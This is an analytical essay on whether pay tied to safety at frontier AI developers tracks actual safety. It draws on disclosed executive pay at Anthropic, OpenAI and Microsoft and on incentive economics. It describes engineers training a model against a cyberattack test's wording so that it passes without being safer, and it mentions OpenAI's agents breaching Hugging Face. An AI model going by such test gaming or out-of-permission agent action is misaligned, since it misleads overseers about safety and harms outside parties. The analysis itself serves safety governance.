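# Whether safety-linked incentives at AI developers track actual safety performance

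## What a safety-linked incentive is, and what it means for it to track safety

A safety-linked incentive is pay, equity, promotion or a penalty that depends on a measure of safety. At a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, a board might cut an executive's bonus after a serious incident, or a team might earn shares for a clean audit. Whether the incentive improves safety depends largely on the measure. A measure tracks safety if it rises and falls with how much the company's conduct and systems reduce the chance and size of serious harm, and continues to do so after people learn that their pay depends on it.

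In a hypothetical case, a product manager at a frontier developer will receive $200,000 if a new model passes its safety tests before a launch date of 1 March. One test consists of 500 requests for help with a cyberattack, and the model passes if it complies with fewer than five. In late January it complies with nine. The manager's engineers could find and fix the weakness behind those nine answers, which would take about three months, or they could spend four days training the model to refuse requests worded much like the ones in the test. They choose the four-day option. The model then complies with two requests, the launch goes ahead and the manager collects the bonus, but attackers who word their requests differently may get as much help as before.

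Developers do require checks of this kind before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before it goes to customers. The company acknowledges that its newer requirements slow its releases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch can keep its date. A launch bonus would give its recipient a personal reason to add to that pressure.

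### The measure, the pay rule and the person paid

The example contains four things that are easy to confuse. Safety performance is how much the company's work on the model lowers the risk of serious harm, which nobody observes directly. The performance measure is the number of harmful answers out of 500. The pay rule pays the whole bonus if that number is four or fewer by 1 March, and nothing otherwise. The person paid is the manager, who sets the engineers' priorities.

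Each of these can fail even if the others are sound. A better test would not remove the deadline, which is what made four days' work more attractive than three months'. Holding back half the bonus for two years would reduce the pressure of the deadline, but the test would be just as easy to train against.

Much of the pay at technology companies is equity, a stake in the company's shares. Restricted stock is shares, or a promise of shares, that an employee keeps only after meeting a condition, usually staying for a set time. The shares vest, or become hers, as she meets the condition, commonly over about four years. A stock option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed when the company grants the option. If that price is $50 and the shares reach $80, the holder gains $30 a share by using the option. If the shares fall below $50, she leaves it unused, so she is no worse off at $5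 than at $20. A holder of restricted stock loses more at $5 than at $20, which matters when the event to avoid is a rare and very large loss.

A company can make either kind of equity safety-linked by adding a safety condition to the vesting schedule or by giving the board power to reduce the number of shares. Equity without such a condition is also an incentive, but it rewards whatever raises the value of the company.

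A measure that suits one recipient may not suit another. An executive controls budgets and launch dates, so a company-wide result reflects at least some of her decisions. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) accepts that a share price, adjusted for market movements, may be a useful measure of a chief executive's contribution, but calls it extremely noisy for employees lower down. A product engineer may be responsible for only one safeguard among many, so a company-wide result may reflect little of her work. A safety researcher may write and run the tests herself, in which case a bonus for passed tests rewards easy tests, and a bonus for flaws found rewards reporting many small ones. An outside auditor gets no bonus from the developer but may depend on the developer for a fee and the next contract. For this reason, Brundage and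 colleagues want the field to urgently explore other ways of paying auditors.

### Why safety is hard to pay for

A salesperson's results can be measured every month and attributed to her, but serious harm from an AI system is rare, so a clean record is weak evidence that a developer is safe. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. Over five years, the careful developer has about a 95% chance of avoiding an accident, and the careless one about 90%. A bonus for a clean record would usually go to both, even though the careless developer's annual risk is twice as high.

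Harm also appears later than revenue. A thief may use a stolen model long after the theft, and a weakness in a safeguard may go unnoticed until somebody looks for it. By then the manager has received the bonus and perhaps changed employers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on compulsory insurance for frontier developers, says that managers' incentives probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits a general worry in the economics of pay. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) gives the example of a manager who neglects a company's long-term health because her bonus emphasises short-term cash flow.

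It is hard to trace a safety failure, or the absence of one, to one person's work. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, including sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment), monitoring of what the model does, and alignment (the model's own disposition to behave as its developers intend). The layers exist so that one can fail without causing harm, so a team whose sandbox leaks may still have a year without incidents because another team's monitor caught every problem. Results also depend on luck and the skill of attackers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sets out the usual advice for such conditions: the harder it is to see the effort behind results, the less pay should depend on them.

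Finally, much of the harm from safety failures falls on people outside the company. The victim of the July 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents was another firm, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The burden of preventing a repeat falls on OpenAI, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. For Baker and colleagues, the ideal performance measure would reflect everything an employee contributes to the value of the firm, including later effects. Even that measure would not reward a safeguard that spares outsiders a loss, however large, if the developer would never have had to pay for it, because the safeguard adds nothing to the firm's value.

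### What can stand in for safety

Because nobody can read safety performance off directly, a pay rule has to use something else. The candidates fall into four groups.

Incident records are counts or descriptions of things that went wrong, such as security breaches or models acting outside their permissions. They concern real events, but an event usually enters the record only if someone inside the company notices it and is willing to report it.

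Evaluations are tests of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, like the 500 requests in the example. They give results before release, while there is still time to act on them, but they cover only the conditions that the testers thought to create.

In an audit, an outsider checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. Audits can cover matters that model tests cannot, such as how the company decides to launch. But Brundage and colleagues observe that developers now have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information.

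Market prices include a company's share price, the premium an insurer charges it, and the odds in a market where traders bet on future incidents. These prices combine the judgements of people with money at stake, but those people may know little about the inside of the company. Share prices also reflect much besides safety.

Evaluations in particular need a pass mark, and for the most severe risks the obvious source is the developer's own frontier safety framework, a policy in which the developer states which severe risks it tests its models for, what level of capability it regards as dangerous, and what it will do when a model reaches that level. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind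 and Meta. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High threshold, for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for capabilities that open a new one. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and those at Critical also need them during development. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time, because Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

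A threshold of this kind measures what a model can do, not how well the company contains it. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same Critical rating in November 2026. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company released the model only to a small group of vetted customers. A bonus for keeping models below Critical would reward weak models or weak testing as readily as good safeguards.

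The developer also writes the framework, applies it and can revise it. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. A revision need not weaken the framework, and OpenAI describes its changes since July as a strengthening, but a person whose pay depends on a threshold should not also help change it. Smaller targets raise the same problem. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for getting round its own safeguards that would match or beat the combined efforts of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding ways round them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the target date as 1 January 2027 and records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. The goal is specific and has a date, so it would be easy to write into a bonus plan. But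 the planned assessment was a report comparing the company's internal findings with those from the bounty, and the company itself marked the goal complete.

### Observable and verifiable

A fact is observable if the people involved can see it. It is verifiable if an outsider, such as a court or an arbitrator, can establish it well enough to enforce a contract that depends on it. Economists call a fact "observable but nonverifiable" when all the parties to a contract can see it but a court cannot establish it (Tirole 1999, *Incomplete Contracts*).

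In the example of the 500 requests, the engineer tries each request once, although a real attacker would try many times, and she counts doubtful answers as refusals. A colleague at the next desk can see that she is running the test carelessly. A year later, a court would have a log showing 500 requests and two failures, along with two expert witnesses who disagree about what a careful test looks like. The court could verify the date of the test, the version of the model and the total in the log, but not the carelessness that the colleague was able to observe.

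Written bonus contracts tend to rely on verifiable facts because courts can enforce terms based on them. A company can still reward what a supervisor sees through a discretionary bonus, but Baker and colleagues explain that the company can then claim the employee did badly and keep the money, restrained only by concern for its reputation as an employer. Under such a bonus, a safety researcher who delayed a launch for good reasons would be relying on the people whose launch it was to treat her fairly.

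Vague wording causes the same problem. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, imagines a power plant that needs pure coal but cannot define purity in advance because there are many possible impurities. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the contract may allow the mine to deliver coal full of ash. A contract that rewards "passing the safety tests" has the same gap once someone invents a kind of attack that the tests don't cover. Several frameworks define their thresholds by whether a model gives "meaningful" help to an attacker, and honest experts could disagree about what counts as meaningful.

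The boundary between what a colleague can see and what an arbitrator can verify can move. Tirole points out that a well-designed contract can sometimes get the parties to reveal what they know through the choices it offers them, but that this fails for past services that no longer affect what either side stands to gain. A careless test of a model that the company has since retired would be an example. Keeping better records is more practical. If the developer fixes the procedure in advance, keeps full transcripts and lets an outsider rerun the test, an arbitrator could verify some of what the colleague saw.

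### Three tests of a measure

Any proposal to pay for safety can be put to three questions:

- Does the measure go up and down with safety before anyone's pay depends on it?
- Does it still do so afterwards?
- Can an outsider check it?

Before pay depended on the 500-request test, models that complied with fewer of the requests may also have given less help to real attackers. Among models that nobody had trained on the test's wording, a fall in compliance from nine requests to two might have been good evidence of a stronger safeguard. With the bonus in place, the fall mainly shows that the engineers knew the test. An outsider could still easily confirm the total, so the measure is verifiable but no longer tracks safety. Conversely, a conscientious supervisor's opinion can track safety closely for years without giving a court anything to enforce.

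Evidence on how well a measure tracks safety is easiest to find for the period before pay depends on it, because researchers can compare test results with later behaviour without knowing anything about bonuses. To study what happens afterwards, they need a company that has tied pay to the measure, independent evidence of how safe its systems were once it had done so, and permission to examine both.

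## What AI developers' pay rewards today

The pay that frontier developers have disclosed mainly rewards staying at the company and raising the value of its shares. Microsoft is a partial exception because it has tied some of its senior leaders' bonuses to cybersecurity since July 2024. Its filings show how the board scored that work and how much money depended on the score.

### Anthropic

Executive pay at Anthropic became public in October 2026 through the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US regulator before selling shares to the public. Chief executive Dario Amodei received $17.96 million for 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. This included a salary of $654,167, about $9.26 million in restricted stock, $4.03 million in options, and $4.01 million in other benefits, including personal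 security. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, had the same salary and equity and received $16.41 million in total. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, received $720,250 and no new equity.

These totals understate how much the three stand to gain from a higher share price. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the Amodeis held 1,717,000 unvested shares at the end of 2025, worth about $30.3 million at $17.66 a share. Anthropic had granted those shares in June and counted each grant as $9.26 million of pay. Each grant therefore gained about $21 million in six months, some 32 times a year's salary. Rao's total leaves out the 14 million options he received on joining in 2024, which let him buy shares at $1.30 each. About 8.2 million of them had yet to vest at the end of 2025. At $17.66 a share, those would bring him roughly $134 million if he stayed until they vested.

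The Amodeis' restricted stock vests in stages from February 2026 if they remain at Anthropic and its registration statement takes effect. Anthropic made further awards in 2026 with what it calls service-based and performance-based conditions, and the performance condition is again that the registration statement takes effect. This condition gives executives some reason to avoid a serious accident, which could delay a listing. But poor sales or a falling stock market could also delay it, and this incentive ends once the company has listed.

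Anthropic says its equity awards are meant to retain its leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. Reports in NDTV Profit and Financial Express, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*, mention no safety condition. That is weak evidence that none exists, because news stories about executive pay focus on totals, and a company can put such a condition in an individual award agreement.

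The founders have also promised to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity, The Straits Times reports. A 5% rise in the share price would have added about $1.5 million to the value of the unvested shares that each of the Amodeis held at the end of 2025, but under the pledge each would keep only about $300,000 of that. A founder who cares about the charities still has a reason to want a higher price, because it would make the gift larger.

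Anthropic relies more on control of its board than on pay to protect its mission from commercial pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested", and the special shares they vote with carry no right to profits. The trustees receive fixed fees, which do not reward them for a higher share price or a safer company.

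Pay is also high below the top of the company. Fortune (2026) found Anthropic advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, before any equity, for staff software engineers. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 before his equity vested and warned that AI could kill all humans. His warning is more credible because he gave up money by leaving. His colleagues have the same financial reason to stay and keep quiet, and one resignation can't show how many of them share his view but are waiting for their shares to vest.

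### OpenAI and the size of a safety bonus

OpenAI pays its staff heavily in stock. This cost $4.4 billion in one year, more than five times the previous year's figure, according to Muppidi and Mascarenhas in *AI Investors’ Dilution Dilemma; Dueling Open Letters for Maguire*. Projections for 2025 put average stock pay at about $1.5 million per employee.

OpenAI has also made it easier for new employees to leave. In December 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped a rule requiring them to stay six months before any of their equity vested. Someone who resigns over a safety dispute in her fourth month now keeps part of her stock. But so does someone who leaves for a competitor, and the change doesn't reward good safety work by those who stay.

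When employees hold this much stock, a cash bonus for safety has to be large to affect a launch decision. Suppose an engineer will receive $50,000 if her team finishes every safety check before it releases a model, and she also holds $1.5 million in stock. If launching early would raise the share price by 5%, her stock would gain $75,000, leaving her $25,000 better off even after losing the whole bonus. She would break even if the share price rose by about 3.3%.

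That calculation assumes she is certain to lose the bonus. If the company would notice the missing checks only half the time, her expected loss falls to $25,000, and a 1.7% rise is enough to cover it.

Her stock also gives her something to lose from an accident. Suppose launching early adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would halve the share price. Her expected loss is $7,500, a tenth of what she gains from launching. The added risk would have to reach 10% to cancel that gain, so she would still expect to profit if it were 5%, a level few people would call safe.

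The 5% rise is an assumption, and it leaves open whether investors would value a developer less for taking such a risk. A single engineer also rarely decides when a model launches. The executives who do usually hold far more stock, so they would need a much larger bonus than she would.

### AI goals in executive pay elsewhere

Pay at the larger listed developers also depends mostly on share value. The Straits Times reports that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, received $10.9 million in 2025, including $8.8 million for his personal security. By a second measure, which includes changes in the value of his unvested shares, he earned $213.9 million.

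Boards can tie pay to unusual conditions when they want to. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, has promised Elon Musk additional shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. A condition based on completed safety audits would be much easier to draft.

In 2026, the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer found that 58 of about 2,500 public companies, or roughly 2%, linked executive pay to AI in any form. These companies reward executives for adopting AI and for the resulting efficiency. An executive with such a goal earns more by deploying AI quickly, and may earn less if she delays a system for testing. An increase in the number of companies with "AI goals" therefore would not show that more of them pay for safety.

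### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft introduced its security bonus after intruders broke into Exchange Online, its email service, in the summer of 2023. VietnamPlus' *Dấu ấn điều hành của CEO Satya Nadella tại Microsoft* recounts the April 2024 findings of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. The panel judged that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and traced it to a series of decisions that gave security too little priority.

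The panel's report came out three months before Microsoft's 2024 fiscal year ended on 30 June. The company's bonus plan had no separate security measure at the time. Financial results decided 70% of chief executive Satya Nadella's cash bonus, and the board's judgement of his work in three operational areas decided the other 30%. In its 2024 proxy statement to shareholders, Microsoft reports an average score of 151.67% for the three areas, where 100% is the target and 200% the maximum. One reason for the score was that Nadella had reaffirmed security as the company's top priority. Together with strong financial results, the score entitled him to $10.66 million, 42% above target.

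Nadella asked the board to pay him less, citing his personal accountability for security, and the board cut his bonus to $5.2 million. The four other executives in the filing received their full bonuses. The year's only visible penalty for weak security therefore came from Nadella's own request rather than the formula, and a chief executive who felt less responsible could have kept the full amount. Even after the cut, his total pay for the year was $79.1 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*, citing The Seattle Times.

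From July 2024 Microsoft based a third of each senior leader's individual performance assessment on security, and it added security to staff reviews. According to Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), the company merged two of the old operational areas to make room for a security category, which decided 10% of Nadella's cash bonus. The board gave him 140% for security, 160% for products, customers and stakeholders, and 155% for culture. The average was again 151.67%.

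Security was Nadella's lowest score of the three, so the board did draw some distinction. The difference between 140% and 160% was worth $150,000 to him, in a year when Windows Central put his total pay at $96.5 million.

The board's reasons for the security score are more about effort than results. It credited Nadella with assigning the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft's main security programme. It also credited him with launching a security programme for European governments and helping more than 700 rural hospitals in the United States. The closest thing to a result is "quantifiable progress" in six areas of the initiative, but the explanation of the score gives no figures for that progress, the number of breaches or the time taken to fix known flaws, and no findings from an outside tester.

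For the financial part of the bonus, by contrast, Microsoft publishes a revenue target of $290.64 billion for the year, a threshold, a maximum and the result, $289.18 billion. Revenue missed the target by half a percent, and the payout for revenue fell to 95.81%. A shareholder can check that the payout fell because revenue fell short, but not whether 140% was the right score for security or what would have brought it down to 90%. The board also took into account Nadella's evaluation of his own performance and the views of executives who work for him.

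A board that uses its judgement can reward work that no count would capture, but its score can only reflect what it knows at the time. Microsoft's 2025 fiscal year ended on 30 June. In July, the company warned customers that attackers were exploiting flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, and that its earlier fixes had not fully closed them. The proxy statement published in October does not mention SharePoint in its reasons for the security score. A company can improve its security and still suffer a breach, so the attack doesn't prove that the score was wrong, but it shows how soon after a bonus year ends a serious weakness can come to light.

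#### How much of the pay depends on security

Microsoft publishes enough about its plan to calculate how much of Nadella's target pay for fiscal 2025 depended on each measure. The amounts below assume he met every target exactly and exclude any adjustment for Microsoft's shareholder return.

| Part of target pay | What it depended on | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Employment | $2.5 million | 4.2% |
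| Cash bonus | Revenue and operating income | $5.25 million | 8.8% |
| Cash bonus | Security, as judged by the board | $0.75 million | 1.25% |
| Cash bonus | Products, customers and culture, as judged by the board | $1.5 million | 2.5% |
| Stock | Growth in cloud revenue | $35 million | 58.3% |
| Stock | Growth in consumer services revenue | $7.5 million | 12.5% |
| Stock | Growth in Xbox revenue | $7.5 million | 12.5% |

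Growth in Xbox revenue therefore counted for ten times as much as security. Nadella could have received between nothing and $1.5 million for security, depending on his score. The adjustment for shareholder return multiplies the stock award by between 0.75 and 1.5, depending on how Microsoft's return over three years compares with that of other large US companies. On a $50 million award, that is a range of $37.5 million, 25 times the range for security.

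For Microsoft's other named executives, half of the cash bonus depends on operational performance. Security is one of three categories within that half, so if they count equally, about a sixth of the bonus depends on security. For Amy Hood, the finance chief, that would be about $417,000 at target, compared with $19.5 million in stock. Microsoft doesn't publish separate security scores for these executives, so shareholders can't tell whether the board distinguished between strong and weak performance on security.

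The company can take back incentive pay if it restates its accounts or if an executive committed, knew of or deliberately ignored a significant legal or compliance violation. A breach resulting from underinvestment, like the one in 2023, would not necessarily meet either condition.

Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million in fiscal 2026. *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* (Constantin, 2026) links the fall to weaker Xbox revenue. Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* adds that every other part of the business met or beat its targets. Xbox may not explain the whole fall, because the stock portion of his pay is an accounting estimate that also reflects how Microsoft's shares have done against the market. The shares had risen 3% in a year when the S&P 500 rose 15%. His cash bonus, the only part of his pay with a security component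 in 2025, rose from $9.6 million to $10.3 million, as Rediff reports.

#### What the case can say about AI safety

Microsoft has shown that a large technology company can tie executive pay to a safety-related measure and publish the score, but it is unclear whether the bonus made the company more secure. Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024, before the bonus took effect, and was also under strong pressure from the US government and customers. Any improvement since then could have come from the initiative or that pressure, and the money at stake for each executive was small enough that it may have made little difference.

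Security is also only part of AI safety. For a frontier developer, security includes preventing the theft of a model and keeping intruders out of the systems that run it. It doesn't cover whether the model helps a customer build a weapon, deceives its users or acts outside its permissions, so a company could earn a perfect security score and still release a dangerous model.

Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's 2025 bonus had no separate category for work on how AI systems behave. That work appears under culture, in a line that credits him with leadership on AI policy, including "the promotion of responsible AI innovation and diffusion". The culture category decided 10% of his cash bonus and also covered recycling servers, protecting land and giving more than 1.5 million people access to clean water.

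## How a measure loses information once pay depends on it

Microsoft's board could have tied a much larger share of Satya Nadella's pay to security. Whether that would have made the company more secure depends on how well the security score would still have measured security once several million dollars a year depended on it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, but their examples are repairmen, teachers and builders, so applying their results to frontier AI developers requires inference.

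### When extra information improves a contract

In the basic model, a principal pays an agent whose work she cannot observe. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives the example of a repairman who looks after a machine. The harder he works, the longer the machine runs on average before it breaks down, but luck also matters, and the owner sees only how long it ran. A flat fee gives him no financial reason to work hard. Paying him more for a longer run does, but it also exposes him to bad luck, and the owner has to compensate him for that risk. In the paper's numerical version, the best compromise produces half the effort the owner would get if she could watch him work.

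Now suppose the machine can also fail because of a part the repairman doesn't service, and the owner can find out which part broke. For a run of the same length, she should pay him more if the part outside his control failed.

Holmstrom proves a general version of this, which economists call the informativeness principle. An extra signal can make both the principal and the agent better off if and only if it adds information about the agent's effort to what the principal already knows. In the paper, x is the result, y is the extra signal and a is effort. The signal is useless when the joint probability of x and y can be written as g(x, y) × h(x, a). Neither factor contains both y and a, so anyone who knows the result learns nothing more about effort from the signal.

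Under this principle, even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use. Holmstrom notes that this includes even the most casual supervision. At a frontier developer, a log of whether a team's own sandbox prevented leaks or another team's monitor caught them adds information about the team's work, so by that standard it should affect the team's pay.

According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists consider the principle the most robust result in this field. Researchers have judged whether chief executives' pay is efficient by looking for informative signals that their contracts leave out. By that standard, a developer wastes information if it ignores its own evaluation results when it sets executive pay.

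The 1979 result has limits, some of which Holmstrom states. It doesn't show how much a signal is worth, which matters when collecting it costs money, and it can fail if the company has already limited itself to a simple type of contract, such as a fixed amount per point. For safety, the most important limit is that the agent chooses only how hard to work. In the model, the repairman can't tamper with the clock that times the machine, or polish the casing while the engine wears out. In his 2016 prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmstrom describes moving from such narrow models to ones in which employees have several tasks and firms rely on much besides money.

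### Paying for one task when another goes unmeasured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics of such pay expected teachers to drill the basic skills being tested and spend less time on curiosity, writing and speaking. Some teachers may also cheat. In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a teacher who had given her classes answers to the statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

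The paper's model assumes that attending to one task makes it harder to attend to another, and that people will do some work without a bonus because they don't mind doing it. For example, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is careful. If she pays a fixed price, he is willing to do a reasonable amount of work and has no reason to favour speed over care. Any bonus for finishing on time shifts all his attention to speed. If careless work is worthless to her however quickly he does it, the fixed price is best, even if he doesn't mind risk.

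The result is this stark because an hour of speed and an hour of care cost the builder exactly the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive a formula for less extreme cases. If the company can measure one task without error and the other not at all, it simplifies to:

best bonus rate = B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, and B₂ is the same for unmeasured work. The last term, d, is how much unmeasured work the employee drops for each extra unit of measured work. Noise in the measure pushes the rate closer to zero.

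Suppose a frontier developer measures work on fixing weaknesses that a standard evaluation covers, worth 1 per unit, but not work on searching for new kinds of attack, worth 3 per unit. If each extra unit of fixing displaces a fifth of a unit of searching, the best bonus rate for fixing is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. If it displaces half a unit, the best rate is 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, which means penalising good scores. Staff could then earn more by scoring badly, so in practice the company does best to pay a flat salary. If each unit of fixing instead leads to an extra fifth of a unit of searching, the best rate is 1.6, which is more than the fixing is worth by itself.

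Pay should therefore sometimes ignore even a perfectly accurate measure of valuable work. The informativeness principle doesn't show this, because the repairman has no second task to neglect.

An employer who can't measure a task can still encourage it by weakening the rewards for work that competes with it. At frontier developers, those rewards are mostly equity. A company worried about rushed launches could reduce how much the people who approve them gain from a higher share price, instead of adding a safety bonus that is small compared with their stock. But those people may then put less effort into the business or leave for a rival that pays more.

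Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat rules as a substitute for incentive pay when performance is hard to judge. At an AI developer, such a rule could ban releasing a model before an independent team approves it. They also find that employers should group tasks into jobs by how easy the results are to measure, so that one employee gets the measurable tasks and a strong bonus while another gets the rest and a flat salary. A developer that followed this advice would not make the same engineer responsible for meeting a launch date and for finding safety problems that could delay it.

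Prendergast (1999) predicts that employers will rarely pay by formula in complex jobs, where people have many opportunities to shift effort between tasks. The scarcity of safety bonuses at frontier developers fits that prediction, but it would also fit a lack of interest in safety.

Chaigneau (2026) offers another explanation, using a model in which firms choose managers as well as their pay. The best choice is a manager who personally cares about whatever the firm measures badly. The firm can then tie her pay strongly to what it measures well and rely on her own preferences to protect the rest. Chaigneau uses this to explain why some companies with environmental and social commitments tie little pay to them but hire chief executives who believe in them. By the same reasoning, a developer that pays its leaders mainly in equity, with no safety condition, may have designed their pay sensibly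 if they care enough about safety. But a company that cared only about its share price could offer an identical contract, so an outsider can't tell the two apart from the pay alone. The arrangement also ends if the leader stops caring about safety or leaves the job.

### What distortion costs

Employees paid on a measure may neglect other tasks, or spend effort on things that raise the score and do nothing else. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two properties. Distortion is the mismatch between what the measure rewards and what the employer values, and risk is the part of the measure that the employee can't control. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, reviews such models under the heading of "get what you pay for" problems.

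In a simple example of distortion, an engineer can put effort into safety work or into gaming a test. Each unit of safety work is worth 1 to the company, and gaming is worth nothing. Her score rises by 1 for each unit of safety work and by k for each unit of gaming, so k measures how easy the test is to game. Each activity costs her half the square of the effort she puts into it, so each extra unit is harder than the last. The company pays her a bonus of s for each point of her score.

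She continues with each activity until one more unit would cost her as much as it earns. That gives s units of safety work and k × s units of gaming. The company has to pay her enough to make all this effort worthwhile, including the gaming, so the surplus that the two of them can share is:

surplus = s − ½s²(1 + k²)

The surplus is largest when s = 1/(1 + k²), and it then equals half of that rate.

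| k | Best bonus rate | Safety work | Gaming | Score | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |

The score is 1 in every row, even though the engineer does five times as much safety work in the top row as in the bottom one. A board that saw only the score would think the three cases were equally good.

The company does much worse if it overlooks gaming and keeps the rate at 1 when k is 2. The engineer then does 1 unit of safety work and 2 units of gaming. Her score is 5, the highest in the example, but the surplus is −1.5. The loss comes entirely from paying for effort wasted on gaming, not from any drop in safety work. People outside the company don't bear that cost, so they would be better off with the higher rate.

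That changes if gaming the measure takes time away from safety work. If each hour of gaming replaces an hour of safety work, an engineer who earns two points an hour for gaming and one for safety work will only game. The engineers who picked a four-day fix over a three-month repair faced much the same choice.

Building on Baker's work, Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, describes the loss from distortion geometrically. One arrow represents the mix of actions that the company values, and another represents the mix that the measure rewards. Without noise, the share of the best possible surplus that the company can obtain is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrows. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees when k is 1, which leaves half the surplus, and about 63 degrees when k is 2, which leaves a fifth.

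Noise does similar damage. With noise in the score and an engineer who dislikes risk, Budde's formula for the best surplus in this example becomes:

surplus = ½ ÷ (1 + k² + rσ²)

σ² is the variance of the noise and r is how strongly she dislikes risk. The surplus is 0.1 both for a noiseless test with k = 2 and for a record that nobody can game but that depends heavily on luck, with rσ² = 4. An evaluation that staff can prepare for is more like the noiseless test, and a count of rare accidents is more like the record, if staff could not hide any accidents. Averaging over more years would reduce the luck in the accident count but would not make the evaluation harder to game.

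Baker had already concluded, in an earlier model that Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss, that a misaligned measure leads an employer to weaken incentives. The table shows this effect, with the best bonus rate falling from 0.5 to 0.2 when k doubles from 1 to 2.

### When some people are better at gaming than others

The company in the example pays one engineer and knows how easily she can game the test. A board comparing several teams, or a regulator comparing several developers, also needs to know whether a high score comes from good safety work or from skill at gaming the test.

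In the model in *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), people differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them by it, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can do more than that. As the stakes rise, or manipulation becomes easier, a person's behaviour reveals more about her gaming ability and less about her natural action.

If gaming raises every team's score by the same amount, the scores can still be used to compare teams. Suppose three teams would score 60, 70 and 80 without a bonus, and the bonus leads each to add 10 points by gaming. Their scores become 70, 80 and 90. The order and the gaps are unchanged, so a prize for the best team would still go to the right one. A fixed pass mark would not work as well. If the pass mark were 75, one team would pass without the bonus and two would pass with it, although none of them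 had become safer.

Information disappears when the teams differ in their ability to game. Suppose that

score = safety + b × gaming ability + noise

where b is zero when nothing depends on the score and grows with the size of the bonus. Let safety and gaming ability vary independently across teams, each with a variance of 1, and let the noise have a variance of 0.5. Safety then accounts for 1/(1 + b² + 0.5) of the variation in scores. That is 0.67 when b is 0, 0.40 when b is 1 and 0.18 when b is 2. In the last case, more than four fifths of the variation between teams has nothing to do with safety.

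A board can also use these shares to judge how far to trust a good result. If a team scores 3 points above average, the best estimate of its safety is 2 points above average when b is 0, but only about half a point above when b is 2.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that safety and gaming ability are unrelated. Good safety engineers may also be good at beating tests, and with a correlation of 0.5 between the two, safety would still account for 53% of the variation in scores when b is 2. But careful teams may be the least willing to game, and with a correlation of −0.5, the figure falls to zero and the score contains no information about safety. A developer could get some idea of which case applies by comparing its teams' scores on a test they had prepared for with their scores on a new one.

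Frankel and Kartik also find that sharing results with more people can make the results less informative for those who already had them. Suppose only a developer's board sees the results of an internal test, and then the company starts publishing them to customers and investors. Staff now have more reason to raise the score, so the board may learn less from it. Customers and investors still learn something, because they had no results before. A developer that wants to inform both groups might publish the results of one test and show the results of another only to the board.

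### Four versions of Goodhart's law

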